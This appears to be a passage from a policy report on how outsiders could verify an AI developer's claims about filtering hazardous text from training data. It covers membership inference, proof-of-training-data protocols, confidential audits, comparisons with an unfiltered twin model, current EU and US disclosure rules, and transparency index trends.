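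Checking whether a filter removed a whole class of documents is somewhat easier than checking whether a model saw one paper, because the verifier can average scores over many documents. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.553 corresponds to a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations between documents the model has seen and those it hasn't. That gap is too small to classify a single document. But with 1,000 suspected documents and 1,000 comparable ones that the model definitely never saw, the averages would differ by about four standard errors, assuming the documents are independent. The verifier would still have to find those unseen documents, and could not feasibly train 128 reference models the size of a flagship model.

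A more basic problem is that text on the web is full of near-duplicates and paraphrases. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that these blur what it means for a document to be in the training data. A filter might remove a paper on reverse genetics but keep a review article that repeats its methods. Membership inference could then correctly show that the paper was absent, although the model might still have learned its methods from the review.

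### Proof of training data

A developer can make its claims easier to check if it prepares before training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure with these steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the document. It combines the hashes into one number, the seed.
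2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data.
3. The developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights, at regular intervals during training.
4. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed and confirms that it produces the stated starting weights and order.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the text used just before it unusually well, as it should if the developer really trained on that text.
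6. The verifier re-runs a few segments of training, especially any in which the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and checks that the results closely match the saved checkpoints.

If H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is a random number chosen by the developer, the seed is:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Swapping one document for another changes the seed and therefore the order of all the data, so a developer can't easily train on one corpus and later invent a different one that fits the same checkpoints.

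The fifth step relies on a short-lived effect. Models remember a passage best just after training on it and then gradually forget it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the researchers measure:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting the segments that the verifier re-runs. In experiments with GPT-2, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data. The memorisation test didn't detect the code, because a verifier can't test for documents nobody has disclosed, but re-running the segment did.

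Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition of data in only a few segments would escape detection. This gap is serious because hazardous knowledge makes up a small part of any corpus. The procedure also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, so it couldn't have verified Moonshot's removal of security tasks from that stage of training Kimi K3.1 Pro. It requires the developer to show its data, weights and code to the verifier, who needs hardware that can reproduce part of the training run.

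The researchers suggest limiting the exposure by disclosing only hashes at first and keeping the full data and weights on a mutually trusted cluster with no outside connection. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check for a public data trust. It predicts that companies will hesitate even if they can encrypt the weights, because the verifier would have to decrypt them to run the test.

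A successful proof would show which data the developer used, but someone would still have to examine the documents to judge how well the filter worked.

### A confidential audit

An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could examine the filter's definition of hazardous text, its threshold, and random samples of what it removed and kept. From these samples, the auditor could estimate how much useful science the filter discarded and how much hazardous text it missed.

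The second measurement takes far more reading because hazardous text is rare. If an auditor reads n randomly chosen documents from the filtered corpus and finds none that are hazardous, the true share is, with 95% confidence, below roughly:

3 / n

An auditor who found no hazardous documents in a random sample of 3,000 could say that they make up less than 0.1% of the corpus. But a corpus of 400 million documents could still contain nearly 400,000 hazardous ones. The auditor would do better to sample heavily from documents that contain suspicious keywords or scored just below the filter's threshold, and lightly from the rest.

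The auditor also needs to know that the samples come from the real training data. If the developer had committed to a list of document hashes before training, the auditor could pick entries at random and ask for the matching documents, without holding the whole corpus.

The public would have to trust the auditor, and much would depend on the terms of the audit. METR's review of OpenAI's fine-tuning tests is the nearest precedent, but it did not cover the filter, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

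### Scores from an unfiltered twin

The methods above concern the data. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data shows how filtering affected the model. But outsiders have to trust the reported score for the unfiltered model, as they do with Moonshot's 90.5%, because releasing that model's weights would defeat the purpose of filtering.

The developer could instead let an outside laboratory test the filtered and unfiltered models on the developer's servers. The laboratory should choose the tests, since a developer could build its filter around the subjects of a particular benchmark and greatly lower the model's score there but not on other tests. A smaller pair of models would cost much less, but might not show how the filter affects a flagship model.

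### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main European and American rules requires a developer to publish how much hazardous text it removed or how well its filter worked.

| Rule | Status | What developers must describe | Details of hazard filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | In force, enforced since August 2026 | Main data sources, broad size range, removal of illegal content | Not required |
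| EU Code of Practice, documentation form | Voluntary; authorities see it on request | Data curation and measures against unsuitable sources | Not specifically requested |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; for the most advanced models | All safety measures and their limitations, in a report to the EU's AI Office | Required if the developer uses filtering as a safety measure, but no set figures |
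| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework for managing catastrophic risks | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework | Not required |

The EU summary is the only one of these that is both public and mainly about training data. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers give a general description of how they removed illegal content, such as child abuse material and terrorist content. A virology paper is legal, so a developer can complete this section without mentioning a filter for dual-use science. Developers report the size of their text data after processing, and only as one of three ranges, the largest being anything over 10 trillion tokens, so readers can't work out how much a developer removed.

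The European Commission set these limits deliberately, because it wanted to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights while keeping confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The AI Office can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether the company used specific content.

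The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to what a verifier needs. It lists filtering training data among its examples of safety measures, and says that such measures should withstand fine-tuning attacks where appropriate. It also commits developers to give some independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. A model trained the same way but on unfiltered data might qualify, but the commitment doesn't require developers to train one.

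The code's *Model Documentation Form* recommends up to 300 words on data curation and up to 400 on detecting unsuitable sources. Its examples of unsuitable material are illegal content, child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data. A developer could also list weapons knowledge as unsuitable, but authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

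The California and New York frameworks cover how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A company that relies on filtering could describe it there, but one sentence might meet the requirement. A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why, but not how well a filter worked.

### Is transparency improving?

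The best-known measure of transparency suggests that AI companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

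Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that scored below the average. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

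Training data was already a weak point in 2024, when developers' average overall transparency score was at its highest. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that only three developers earned points on six or more of the ten data indicators, and six earned two points or fewer. Training data remained opaque in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

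The index is only a rough guide to hazard filtering. Three of its 2025 indicators cover how and why a company processed its data, so a company could earn points by describing a filter. The indicators on safety measures cover only those applied in post-training, so a company gets no credit under them for showing that a pretraining filter worked. IBM's score of 95 does show that a commercial company can disclose a great deal.

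### The least a developer could disclose

What a developer needs to publish depends on what it claims. To make "we filtered the data" testable, it would have to give:

- a definition of hazardous text clear enough for another expert to sort documents in roughly the same way
- the share of text removed at each stage of training, and of tasks removed from reinforcement learning
- the filter's precision and recall at the threshold used, measured on real documents that an outside auditor selected and labelled.

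None of this reveals a source, a keyword or a removed document. An auditor could then prove the developer wrong, for instance by finding that a filter with a claimed recall of 95% missed 20% of the hazardous documents in the sample.

A developer that claims its filter made a model less dangerous should publish test scores for a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, with an outsider choosing the tests. Both models can be smaller than the developer's flagship model, as long as the unfiltered one scores well above chance and the developer states their size. If the developer releases the filtered model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered model's score.
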